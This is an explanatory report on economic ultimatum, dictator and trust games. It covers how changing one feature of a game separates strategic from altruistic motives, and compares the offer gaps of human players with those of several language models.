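# Strategic and altruistic motives in language models' ultimatum, dictator and trust games

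## The three games and the two motives

The ultimatum, dictator and trust games are short experiments in which two players divide money. Economists use them to study why people give away money they could keep, and researchers now run the same games on large language models. In one prompt from *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioral-science tasks for AI models, the model proposes a division of $100 and a second player accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. An offer of $50 alone doesn't show whether the model gives any weight to the other player's income or offers half only because the other player might reject a smaller amount.

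Even an offer above half could be either strategic or altruistic. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran the ultimatum game on six models, some of which offered well over half of the money. Araujo and Uhlig suggest in one version of the paper that training for politeness may have gone too far, but in the abstract of another they attribute such offers to the risk of refusal.

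### Rules and self-interested predictions

Each game has a benchmark, which is what two purely self-interested players would do. This report uses "self-interested" as *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) does, for people who do not care about the outcomes of others. Such players want as much money as they can get and are neither kind nor spiteful.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say $10 in whole dollars. If she accepts, both receive their shares; if she rejects the offer, both get nothing. Economists predict what self-interested players will do by backward induction, which means working back from the last decision. A self-interested responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. The proposer can foresee this, so he offers $1 and keeps $9. (The theory also allows an offer of $0, which leaves her indifferent between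 accepting and rejecting.) She could announce beforehand that she will refuse anything under $4, but a proposer who knows she is self-interested will ignore this, because once he has offered $1, she would only lose a dollar by refusing. This outcome is called a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing course at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

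In practice, human proposers offer around 40 percent on average (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*). The smallest share human responders will accept, their acceptance threshold, is often well above the minimum offer. Researchers can ask for this threshold directly. In a prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model playing responder names a single whole number, which commits it to rejecting every lower offer.

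In the dictator game, one player again divides $10, but the recipient cannot reject the split. The dictator has no response to anticipate, so a self-interested one keeps all $10.

The trust game has a sender and a trustee. In *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004), both begin with $10. The sender may pass on any part of her $10, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If she passes on everything, the trustee receives $30, and the pair hold $40 instead of $20. If he then returns $15, she ends with $15 and he ends with $25, so both are better off than at the start. But if both players are self-interested, the trustee, who moves last, keeps whatever he receives, and the sender foresees this and sends nothing.

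Playing more rounds does not change that prediction as long as the number of rounds is fixed and known. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) gives a transfer of $0 for both the single game and the finitely repeated one. In the last round the trustee will keep everything, so the sender sends nothing. The trustee then has no future transfers to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument requires a known last round and two players who are each certain that the other is self-interested. If either condition fails, a selfish trustee can gain by returning money in one round so that the sender sends again in the next.

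### Reasons for giving

A strategic motive is a reason to give that depends on what the other player, or an onlooker in the game, may do next. It requires no kindness. For example, a proposer with $100 is choosing among three offers, and she believes that responders always accept $50, accept $30 70% of the time, and accept $20 half the time. Offering $50 leaves her with $50 for certain. Offering $30 gives her a 70% chance of keeping $70, which is worth $49 on average, and offering $20 is worth only $40. So she offers half, even though she cares only about her own money. In general, such a proposer picks the offer *x* that maximizes (100 − *x*) × *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the chance that the responder accepts. She departs from the benchmark because she doubts that the responder is as selfish as she is.

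A player with an altruistic motive cares about the other player's payoff for its own sake. If the responder can no longer reject the offer, a proposer who shared only to avoid rejection will offer nothing, while one who wanted the other player to have $50 will still give it.

Reciprocity means rewarding kind acts or punishing unkind ones at a cost to oneself, with no later gain expected. Cox calls the rewarding side "conditional kindness", as opposed to the altruist's unconditional kindness. Kagel and Wolfe (2000), in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, describe the punishing side, negative reciprocity, as a willingness to punish people who knowingly do one harm. Suppose a trustee returns $10 when the sender chose to send the money, but would return nothing if it had reached him by luck. His motive is reciprocity rather than altruism, and if he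 will never meet the sender again, it is not strategic either. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, use the term "strong reciprocity" for this willingness to repay gifts and punish unfairness even between anonymous strangers who meet once.

Reputation gives people a strategic reason to be generous when others are watching. The recipient in a dictator game cannot do anything to the dictator, but an observer may later decide whether to do business with her. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* describes an experiment in which players avoided free-riding on others' contributions in a public goods game when its rounds alternated with rounds of a game that rewarded a good reputation. Secrecy separates reputation from the other motives, because a dictator who cares only about her reputation stops giving once nobody can find out, whereas altruists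 and people with a favor to repay still give. Cox therefore had subjects collect their earnings from locked mailboxes with coded keys, so that not even the experimenter could link a choice to a person.

People may also follow fairness norms, which are shared standards of what one ought to do. In these games, the norm is usually an equal split. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) argue that people bring such norms into the laboratory and differ in how much they mind breaking them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes this as a psychological cost that grows with a person's readiness to follow rules and with the gap between what she gives and what the norm prescribes. Someone who follows the norm splits evenly even in private and with a powerless recipient, so neither fear of refusal nor concern for reputation explains her behavior. Unlike a reciprocator,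 she also splits evenly with a recipient who cheated her earlier.

Norms are harder to tell from altruism, but changing the price of giving can separate them. In one dictator prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, every dollar the model gives up becomes four for the other player. Someone who aims at equal payoffs now gives up only $20 of the $100, which leaves both players with $80. Someone who cares about the recipient's income has little reason to cut back from $50 to $20, because each dollar given now adds four times as much to that income.

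### Subtraction

Economists separate these motives by changing one feature of a game, holding the rest fixed, and inferring the motive from the change in behavior. Suppose a group of players offer 45 percent on average in the ultimatum game and give 25 percent in a matched dictator game. Only the veto has changed, so the offer gap of 20 percentage points measures how much the players gave because of it. The other 25 points are residual giving, which fear of refusal cannot explain. Residual giving need not be altruism. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists fairness norms and self-image alongside altruism as common interpretations of dictator giving. The offer gap can also be negative, when players give more to someone who cannot refuse. Such a reversed gap is hard to reconcile with a strategic motive.

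Cox applied the method to the trust game with three groups of people. Group A played the ordinary game. In group B the second player could send nothing back, so any money first players sent could not come from trust that they would get some back. Cox kept the tripling in group B because even a mild altruist may send something when giving up $1 gives another person $3.

Group C tested the trustee's motives. The first player made no choice, and Cox gave each pair the amounts that a pair in group A had held after the sender's move. If a sender in group A had passed on $5, one pair in group C began with $5 for the first player and $25 for the second, and the second player then decided how much to hand over. The money and options matched those in group A, but nobody in group C had a favor to repay, so the difference between what second players handed over in the two groups measures reciprocity.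 Cox did not tell group C that other people's choices had determined their amounts, because knowing this might have made them feel indebted.

Each of Cox's pairs met only once, so these comparisons can't measure whether trustees return money in the hope of gaining from later interaction. To measure that, the experimenter has to vary whether the players can interact again. The return gap is the share a trustee returns when future interaction is possible minus the share returned when it is not. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), for example, has model players in both a single trust game and a seven-round game where the sender gets a fresh $10 each round.

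Small changes to the dictator and ultimatum games can isolate reciprocity without a trust game. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary dictator game with one in which the recipient had first given the dictator between 1 and 10 euros. To look for punishment, they compared a responder who receives a low offer with a person who chooses between the same two outcomes, an unequal split or nothing for anyone, when no proposer has chosen the split. If refusals are more common when a proposer made the offer, the extra refusals are a response to the proposer's choice, because the payoffs are the same in both cases.

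All of this depends on changing only one thing between games, which is difficult when the games are made of words. The dictator and ultimatum prompts in *BehaviorBench* differ in the veto, but the ultimatum prompt also names the roles "Proposer" and "Responder" and asks for a proposal, while the dictator prompt asks for a decision. A model might react to any of these differences. Polachek and colleagues took more care. They wrote the dictator instructions by editing the ultimatum ones as little as possible, and kept the word "proposer" in both.

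The payoffs can also differ from those of the standard game. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) wanted to set ultimatum games in everyday stories, but found it very hard to invent convincing reasons for the proposer to lose anything after a refusal. Their version, in which only the receiver loses, still tests whether a receiver will turn down an insulting offer. But the proposer has no money at risk, so comparing it with the dictator game would not measure fear of refusal. Chan and colleagues also insist on stating whether the players will meet again, because a single game and a repeated one call for different behavior.

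Even a clean comparison may not fully separate the motives. It assumes that removing the veto doesn't change the altruistic part of an offer, but some people may give more to a recipient because he is powerless. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) repeated Cox's experiment and found no clear distinction between reciprocity and concern for the other player's payoff.

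### A language model as a player

A model plays one of these games by answering a prompt that assigns it a role, states the rules and sets the form of the reply, which may be a number alone or a number with a short rationale. The model generates its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece of text at random from weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. The same prompt can therefore yield $50 on one run and $40 on the next, so researchers run it many times. Araujo and Uhlig collected 50 answers for each combination of model, sum and type of player, and Polachek and colleagues collected 150 for each condition. Each run starts with no memory of earlier ones, so even in a repeated game the model has only the information about past rounds that the researcher includes in the prompt.

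Researchers can easily repeat a game with a language model many times. Schmidt and colleagues analyzed almost 600,000 valid replies from a single model. With that many replies, even a trivial difference passes a significance test, so the size of a difference matters more than its *p*-value. A set of 150 answers from one model shows how that model's output varies, so it isn't equivalent to a sample of 150 people.

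The games also usually involve no real money. Polachek and colleagues kept the wording of a human experiment and so promised the models private cash payments, which no model could collect. Calling a model "selfish" in such a game can only mean that it picks answers that raise the number assigned to "you".

Studies differ in whether the model plays for itself or advises a user. One prompt from Araujo and Uhlig reads, "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person". Another prompt in the same study begins, "I need your help with an economic problem", and the $10 belongs to the user, so a generous suggestion gives away the user's money. Schmidt and colleagues asked only for advice, partly because people do ask chatbots for it and partly because, in their view, GPT-3.5 lacks the self-knowledge to answer for itself. This choice can greatly affect the offers. Araujo and Uhlig estimate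 that offers from Meta's Llama 3.3 fell by about 72 percentage points when the prompt changed from playing for itself to advising a user.

A third group of studies has the model imitate a human. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) tells it to "pretend that you are a human" with listed traits, including either a concern for fairness or selfishness. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 53 people, each with a name, age, job and background, and ran the trust game once in the character of each. Polachek and colleagues begin even their standard prompt by telling the model to respond "as if you are human". An answer to such a prompt is closer to a prediction of what a person would do than to the model's own choice, and a model can predict people well without sharing their motives.

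We can therefore ask whether a model that plays these games shows the human pattern, offering more when the other player can refuse and returning more when the other player can come back for another round, and whether it does so for the human reasons. The second question is harder, partly because models learn from text that includes the published experiments and may be copying the results. In one of Polachek and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, wrote that proposers in many experiments offer 30 to 40 percent to avoid rejection. But Araujo and Uhlig read the rationales that their models gave and concluded that copying from the experimental literature played little or no part.

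## What the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers measures

Economists have had trouble interpreting generous ultimatum offers. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) tested the fairness hypothesis, which holds that fairness alone explains the offers. It predicts that offers in the ultimatum and dictator games will follow the same distribution.

### The original comparison

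In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, some pairs played the ultimatum game and others the dictator game, some for real money and some for imaginary money. According to *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998), dictators sat in one room and recipients in another, nobody knew who their partner was, and each person played once. The instructions described a sum of $5, or $10 in one paid session, as "provisionally allocated" to the pair, and invited the dictator to propose a division.

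When players earned real money, offers in the two games differed significantly, and doubling the sum did not change this. In the $10 dictator game, 79% of dictators gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, put the most common ultimatum offer at half and the most common dictator gift at zero, perhaps because they had the $5 dictator sessions in mind. The contrast is clearest among the larger offers. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, point out that only about 20% of the dictators gave $4 or more out of $10. When they ran the ultimatum game with the same instructions, more than 85% of proposers offered at least that much.

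Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone cannot explain what proposers do. Fear of refusal alone can't explain the results either, since about four in five dictators gave money to someone who couldn't refuse it.

The results also depended on whether players were paid. When players earned money, both games gave similar results when repeated, but the unpaid ultimatum game did not. Dictators gave different amounts with and without pay. This complicates the choice of a human benchmark for language models, because the unpaid human results are the closer match but also the less reliable.

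### Averages across experiments

Later researchers pooled the results of many experiments. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, collected 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The share offered fell as the sum grew relative to national income per person, but by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest sums in the data. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the sum.

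Subtracting one average from the other gives an offer gap of about 12 points. But the averages come from two meta-analyses whose experiments were chosen separately, so some of the gap could come from differences in how the experiments were run. In *Social preferences across different populations*, Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues applied nearly the same rules to both games. They kept only experiments with real money, anonymous partners, roles assigned by chance and at least eight possible divisions, and dropped any that called the players "buyer" and "seller". This left 96 observations of the ultimatum game and 144 of the dictator game, with average offers of 41.5% and 25.3%, a gap of 16 points. After a correction for publication bias, the averages were 42.6% and 30.6%, again a gap of 12 points.

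The gap also varies widely between countries. Cochard and colleagues estimate it at 17.7 points for the most economically developed country in their data and 6.0 points for the least developed, where it is not statistically significant. Most of the difference comes from dictators' estimated gifts, which fall from 36% to 21% as development rises, while ultimatum offers fall only from 42% to 38%. Part of this may reflect the experimental setting, because researchers in poorer countries more often work outside laboratories. In one of the paper's regressions, dictators in laboratories gave about 6 points less than those elsewhere, and proposers offered about 3 points more. So there is no single human gap to compare a model's with, and most of the familiar figures come from students in laboratories in rich countries.

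### A proposer's calculation

A selfish proposer, as Hoffman and colleagues also model her, weighs the money she keeps by the chance that the responder accepts. To cover people who care about the other player as well, let *s* be the share offered and *p*(*s*) its chance of acceptance in the proposer's opinion. Let *u*(1 − *s*, *s*) be the value she places on keeping 1 − *s* while the responder gets *s*, and count a refusal as zero. She then chooses the *s* that maximizes

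*p*(*s*) × *u*(1 − *s*, *s*).

A dictator can't meet with a refusal, so she maximizes *u*(1 − *s*, *s*) alone.

Human responders turn down low offers. Among the Kenyan farmers in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, nobody accepted an offer of zero and almost half rejected an offer of 30%. Cooper and Kagel report that responders in a typical experiment refuse low offers so often that proposers earn the most by offering around 40 to 45%.

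Suppose a proposer believes that responders always accept offers of 40% or more, and that below 40% the chance of acceptance is proportional to the offer. Then *p*(*s*) = min(1, 2.5*s*), so she expects responders to accept an offer of 20% half the time and always reject an offer of nothing. Three people with this belief but different values of *u* would behave as follows.

| Player | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Offer gap |
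|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: *u* = 1 − *s* | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| Partly altruistic: *u* = (1 − *s*)^0.8 × *s*^0.2 | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Equal splitter: *u* is highest at *s* = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The selfish player keeps everything as a dictator. As a proposer, she expects to earn 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the sum by offering 20%, 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 by offering 30%, and 0.60 by offering 40%. Offering more than 40% would give up money without making acceptance any more likely, so she offers 40%.

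The partly altruistic player most prefers to give the other person 20%, a division she values at about 0.61. But as a proposer she expects half of all responders to refuse 20%, which lowers its expected value to 0.30. She values the 40% division slightly less, at 0.55, but is certain that offer will be accepted. The equal splitter already prefers an offer that everyone accepts, so the responder's veto doesn't change her offer.

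All three players hold the same belief about responders and take it into account in the same way, yet their gaps are 40, 20 and 0 points. The gap therefore measures how much the veto adds to what a player would have given anyway, not how strategically she thinks. Cochard and colleagues call this added amount a "strategic gift", and someone who already gives a lot has less room for it. The ultimatum offer alone is even less informative, since the selfish and the partly altruistic player both offer 40%.

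The gap also depends on how strict the proposer thinks responders are. If the selfish player believes they always accept 20% or more, so that *p*(*s*) = min(1, 5*s*), she offers 20% and has a gap of 20 points, the same as the partly altruistic player had with stricter responders. A researcher needs the dictator gift as well as the gap to tell the two players apart.

A study that reports only the mean gift and the mean offer also hides differences between individuals. Suppose half of a group are selfish, half are equal splitters, and everyone has the original belief. On average they give 25% and offer 45%, a gap of 20 points, but the gap is 40 points for each selfish person and zero for each equal splitter. In the dictator game of Forsythe and colleagues, some people gave nothing, some gave half, and others gave $3, which puts them between these two types.

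The model assumes that *u* is the same in both games. Economists have good reason to try this, because one set of preferences can explain a lot of behavior in both. Cooper and Kagel describe a model by Fehr and Schmidt (1999) in which people dislike inequality. With two players, a person's utility is her own money, minus α for every dollar she is behind the other player or β for every dollar she is ahead. When a dictator who is ahead gives away a dollar, her lead shrinks by two dollars. She gains 2β and loses 1, so she gives only if β is more than one half, and then she keeps giving until the shares are equal.

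In the same model, a responder who gets a share *s* below one half has a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). She refuses when this is negative, that is, when *s* is below α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1, she refuses anything under a third. If α varies from person to person, more responders accept larger offers, which produces the rising *p*(*s*) that a selfish proposer must take into account. Unless β is exactly one half, a dictator in this model gives either nothing or half, so explaining gifts in between, such as the $3 ones, requires a curved utility function.

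### Why the gap should not be negative

In the table, nobody offers less than she gives. This holds for every player who meets three conditions:

1. The chance of acceptance never falls as the offer rises.
2. The player values each division the same in both games.
3. Her favorite division is at least as good to her as a refusal that leaves both players with nothing.

To prove it, let *u*(*s*) stand for *u*(1 − *s*, *s*) and let *d* be the dictator gift. Since *d* is the gift she likes best, *u*(*s*) is never greater than *u*(*d*). For any offer *s* smaller than *d*, the first condition implies that *p*(*s*) is no greater than *p*(*d*).

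If *u*(*s*) is zero or positive, then *p*(*s*)*u*(*s*) ≤ *p*(*d*)*u*(*s*) ≤ *p*(*d*)*u*(*d*). If *u*(*s*) is negative, then *p*(*s*)*u*(*s*) is at most zero, while *p*(*d*)*u*(*d*) is at least zero by the third condition. Either way, offering *s* is no better than offering *d*. So if a best ultimatum offer exists, as it must when players choose among whole dollars, some best offer is at least as large as the dictator gift.

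The word "some" allows for ties. A player who is certain that the responder will refuse every offer has no reason to prefer one offer to another, so she might make a low one. Ties disappear, and every best offer is at least *d*, if she strictly prefers *d* to any other division and to a refusal, and thinks the responder might accept it.

The proof doesn't require the player to be selfish or right about responders, and it allows for risk aversion, which the shape of *u* can represent. If someone reliably gives more as a dictator than she offers as a proposer, and ties are not the reason, then one of the conditions fails or she isn't choosing what she thinks is best. Adding more altruism or more fear of rejection to the model won't explain this pattern.

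The first condition fails for some people. *Why people reject advantageous offers* (Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang, 2004) reports an ultimatum experiment in China in which groups played as responders and discussed their decisions on video. 53% of the responders said they would turn down some offers for being too generous. Their reasons included concern for the other side, moral objections, not expecting offers that high, and a dislike of certain numbers.

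This can produce a reversed gap only for someone who would give more than half as dictator, because the proof compares *d* only with smaller offers. Suppose someone's *u* is (1 − *s*)^0.3 × *s*^0.7, so she would give 70%, and she believes that responders always accept half but accept 70% only six times in ten. Offering 70% is then worth about 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.33 to her, and offering half is worth 0.50. If these are her only options, she offers half and has a reversed gap of 20 points.

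Few human dictators give that much. When Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator experiment in which nobody could trace the gifts, one of 36 subjects gave $9 of $10. But Araujo and Uhlig found that some language models offer well over half in the ultimatum game, so this explanation is worth testing for models. A researcher can ask the model how likely the responder is to accept offers of 50%, 70% and 90%.

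The second condition fails if a player's idea of a good division depends on whether the other person has a veto. In *Less power or powerless* (2008), people played a modified ultimatum game in which the balance of power varied. Offers fell as power moved toward the proposer, as the proposer model predicts, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all. The paper attributes this rise to a change in framing.

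Such a change can be enough to reverse the gap for a single player. Suppose she thinks 30% is a reasonable offer to an opponent and 50% is right for someone at her mercy, and she believes responders accept 30%. She then offers 30% in the ultimatum game and gives 50% in the dictator game. Her reason for the larger gift is altruistic or moral but applies only in the dictator game, so a reversed gap is not in itself a sign of confusion.

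The third condition is much harder to violate. A dictator can usually keep everything, so the condition fails only if she would rather both players get nothing than accept any division on offer. Someone who objected to taking the experimenter's money at all might feel this way, and might then make a low ultimatum offer in the hope that it would be refused.

A player who misreads the rules or chooses partly at random can also reverse the gap. A small reversal in a few runs is therefore weak evidence of a motive, and a researcher should check that it persists across repeated runs and reworded prompts before trying to explain it by one.

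### What a gap of zero can mean

A player may offer the same share in the ultimatum game as she gives in the dictator game because she expects responders to accept what she would give anyway. This is true of the equal splitter, and of the partly altruistic player if she believes that responders always accept 20%. Both would change their offers if they expected stricter responders.

She may instead believe that responders accept any offer. Then *p*(*s*) is 1 for every offer, and the ultimatum game becomes a dictator game to her. If she is selfish, she gives nothing in the dictator game and offers nothing (or the minimum) in the ultimatum game, which is close to the textbook prediction for self-interested players. If she likes to give 20%, she does so in both games.

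A proposer who offers half in both games may also have failed to notice that the games differ. A person who skims the instructions might split the money evenly each time out of habit, and a language model might answer "$50" whenever a prompt asks it to divide $100 between two people. The model's answers would then look the same as those of someone who deliberately splits equally.

The average gap can also be zero when individual gaps are not. If half of a group offers 20 points more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game and the other half offers 20 points less, the mean gap is zero even though the veto changes everyone's offer.

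The size of the gift narrows these possibilities. Someone who gives nothing in either game can't be an equal splitter. If a player gives 50% in both, several explanations remain, and the researcher has to change what the player believes to tell them apart. For example, she can tell the proposer that this responder refuses anything under 60%. An equal splitter who understands the rules and would rather have 40% than nothing will then offer 60% but still give 50% as a dictator. A player who can't tell the games apart will stay at 50% in both. Asking proposers beforehand how likely acceptance is will also identify those who think responders accept anything.

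Cochard and colleagues interpret the small gaps in less developed countries as fairness. They call a dictator fair if she gives at least as much as proposers offer in the ultimatum game, assuming that proposers correctly guess what responders will accept and are indifferent to risk. Dictators in the least developed countries give an estimated 36 to 39%, depending on the measure of development, so many of these gifts may be large enough for responders to accept. But the estimated gaps there range from about 3 to 6 percentage points and are uncertain, so the lack of a significant gap doesn't establish that the gap is zero. The averages also can't show whether the players had correct beliefs about refusals.

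### Does removing the veto also change what seems fair?

A positive gap may also arise because people judge fairness differently in the two games. The money may seem to belong to both players until they agree if the responder has a veto, but to belong to the dictator from the start if she has none. A person could then think it fair to offer 40% in the ultimatum game and 20% in the dictator game. His offers would differ by 20 percentage points even if he had no fear of refusal, and they would exactly match those of the partly altruistic player in the table.

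Hoffman and colleagues showed that entitlement has a large effect on offers even when the rules stay the same. They suspected that the phrase "provisionally allocated" suggested shared ownership. So in some sessions they described the game as a sale, in which a seller names a price, and gave the seller's role to the highest scorers on a current-events quiz. They told them in the instructions that they had earned the role. With both changes, fewer than 45% of proposers in the ultimatum game offered $4 or more, compared with over 85% under the original instructions. In the dictator game, only 4% gave $4 and nobody gave $5.

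Ultimatum offers may have dropped because proposers expected responders to accept less from someone who had earned the role, not because proposers cared less about fairness. That would change *p* but not *u*. The dictator game has no *p*, so the drop there must come from what dictators thought they ought to give or what they thought others would think of them. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-examined the data behind Engel's meta-analysis and found that dictators also give less when they can take money from the recipient, an effect that Engel had reported as insignificant.

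A researcher can test whether the veto works through fear or through a sense of shared ownership by letting the responder refuse without hurting the proposer. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick did this in a 1995 experiment that Bolton and colleagues summarize. Each proposer divided $4 by choosing between an even split and an uneven one, which ranged from $2.20 for the proposer and $1.80 for the responder to $3.80 and $0.20. In the ultimatum version, a refusal left both players with nothing. In the "impunity" version, a responder who refused the uneven split lost her own share, but the proposer kept his.

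A third group played the ultimatum version under a procedure that prevented the experimenter from knowing who had chosen what. This tested whether proposers make generous offers to look good to the experimenter. Each group had ten proposers and ten responders, who played ten rounds and never met the same partner twice.

Bolton and Zwick counted how often the proposer chose the uneven split and the responder accepted it, as self-interested players would. In the last five rounds this happened in 30% of the ordinary ultimatum games, 46% of the anonymous ones and 100% of the impunity games. Responders in the impunity games could still refuse, so the ability to refuse was not enough to make proposers offer an even split. A wish to impress the experimenter could not explain much either, because hiding the choices from him had a far smaller effect than making refusal harmless to the proposer. Bolton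 and Zwick took this as strong support for the view that proposers fear punishment.

Experimenters still need to keep anonymity equal when they compare the two games. In Hoffman and colleagues' anonymous dictator game, two-thirds of dictators gave nothing and only two of the 36 gave half. Subtracting these gifts from ordinary ultimatum offers would widen the gap, but some of the increase would come from the anonymity rather than the missing veto. The effect of anonymity is uncertain, since Bolton and colleagues found no reduction in giving when they made their dictator game anonymous.

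The 100% result is less extreme than it looks, because the uneven splits averaged $3 to $1. A proposer who chose the uneven split every time still gave away 25% of the money over the ten rounds, which is about what dictators give in an ordinary game. Bolton and colleagues found in a 1998 experiment that dictators decide how much to give in total over a whole session. People who divided $1 ten times gave about as much altogether as people who divided $10 once. The impunity proposers may therefore have been as generous as other dictators, because the uneven splits already gave away their usual amount. This supports the view that proposers fear refusal, since it suggests that people who face a harmless refusal give about what they would give if no refusal were possible.

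A flaw in the impunity game is harder to dismiss. If the responder refused, the proposer kept his money after offering an uneven split but lost it after offering an even one, so the generous choice was the only risky one. Bolton and colleagues thought refusals of an even split too unlikely to matter, and *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games*, which replicates the impunity game with several variations, confirms that almost nobody refuses one. But it finds that proposers act as if a considerable share of responders would. If so, some of Bolton and Zwick's proposers may have avoided the even split because they feared losing their money, and the experiment understates how much they would have given without that fear.

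A better test would make every refusal harmless to the proposer and let him choose from the full range of divisions. The stories by Chan and colleagues, in which only the receiver loses by refusing, come close. If a model offered much less in such a story than in a matched one where both players lose if she refuses, the receiver's right to refuse could not explain the difference, because she has it in both.

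## Ultimatum and dictator offers by language models

In an early comparison of the two games, Schmidt and colleagues had text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, advise people who had 10 euros to divide. On average, the model suggested giving 6.44 euros in the dictator game but offering 4.13 euros in the ultimatum game, a reversed offer gap of −23 percentage points. The difference is large, about one and a half times the standard deviation of the suggestions, so its statistical significance doesn't depend on the huge number of replies.

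The suggested ultimatum offer is close to what human proposers offer, but the suggested dictator gift is more than twice the human average of 28% in Engel's meta-analysis.

Schmidt and colleagues found a negative gap at all three temperatures they tried: −27 points at 0.5, −23 at the default of 1 and −19 at 1.5. Raising the temperature moved both averages toward 5 euros, the middle of the scale, as added noise would. The gap was widest at the lowest temperature, where the model's answers were least random, so random error is an unlikely cause of the reversal. The gap also stayed negative when the prompt gave the age and gender of the person asking for advice.

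### GPT-3.5's mistakes about the rules

Experimenters often ask people control questions to check that they understand a game. Schmidt and colleagues asked the model such questions ten times each. It answered every question about the dictator game correctly but failed a basic one about the ultimatum game. When asked how much person A ends up with if A proposes to send 2 euros and person B rejects, the model answered 10 euros every time, but the right answer is nothing. Eight times out of ten, it said the responder would end up with 7 euros after accepting an offer of 2, and it never gave the responder's correct payoff after a rejection.

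If the model's advice was based on the same mistake, it treated refusal as costing proposers nothing, so there was no reason to protect them against it. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-3.5's advice would account for the risk of refusal without that mistake.

But the mistake could explain only a gap of zero, not the gap of −23 points. If the model assumes that a refusal leaves the proposer with all 10 euros and the responder with none, then a refusal has the same outcome as a dictator giving nothing. The model recommended that the dictator give 6.44 euros instead. By that ranking, a refusal is worse than an accepted offer of 6.44 euros, and a lower offer can only make refusal more likely. A player with this false belief would therefore still offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as she gives in the dictator game.

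Schmidt and colleagues speculate that the model treats the dictator game as an occasion for kindness and the ultimatum game as a competition. That would mean it values the same division differently in the two games. They could not test this with their design.

The model also suggested dictator offers in a version of the game where the recipient had first given the dictator some money. Its suggestions rose by about 0.45 euros for each euro received, which is consistent with reciprocity. But it suggested giving less to a recipient who had made a small gift than to one who had given nothing, and only a gift of 10 euros raised the suggestion above 6.44 euros. Neither altruism nor reciprocity explains why a slightly generous stranger should get less than an unknown one, so it is risky to interpret 6.44 euros as a measure of how much the model weighs other people's income.

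At the lowest temperature, the model almost never advised responders to refuse an offer, and even at the highest it rarely did so more than 10% of the time. A proposer who expected responders to follow this advice could safely offer 1 euro. The model's suggested offer of about 4 euros is therefore inconsistent with its advice to responders, though it matches how people behave.

### Ten models and five sums

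Polachek and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with ten models. They took their ultimatum instructions from a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India, where wages were low enough for researchers to offer sums that were very large relative to local pay. The original four sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest equal to about 1,600 hours of local pay. Polachek and colleagues added a fifth sum, 200,000 rupees. In each query, they told the model that it already had either no money or 493 rupees, roughly what some of the villagers had earned in an earlier task. They requested 150 answers for each combination of game, sum and wealth, for a total of 3,000 per model.

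Five models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1) offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game. The only exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo at 200,000 rupees, when it gave 16% in the dictator game and offered 10% in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues classed the other five models as showing the opposite pattern.

The averages below cover the four sums that the villagers also divided. The last column gives the smallest and largest gaps across all five sums. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded means that Polachek and colleagues report for each sum.

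| Player | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Offer gap (points) | Range of gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 31% | 14 | 1 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% | 14 | 10 to 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 14% | 13 | −6 to 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | 4% | 16 | 6 to 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% | 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% | −2 | −15 to 20 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% | −12 | −19 to −5 |
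| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% | −26 | −32 to −18 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | 37% | −31 | −47 to −12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% | −6 | −13 to 0 |
| Villagers | 19% | no data | no data | no data |

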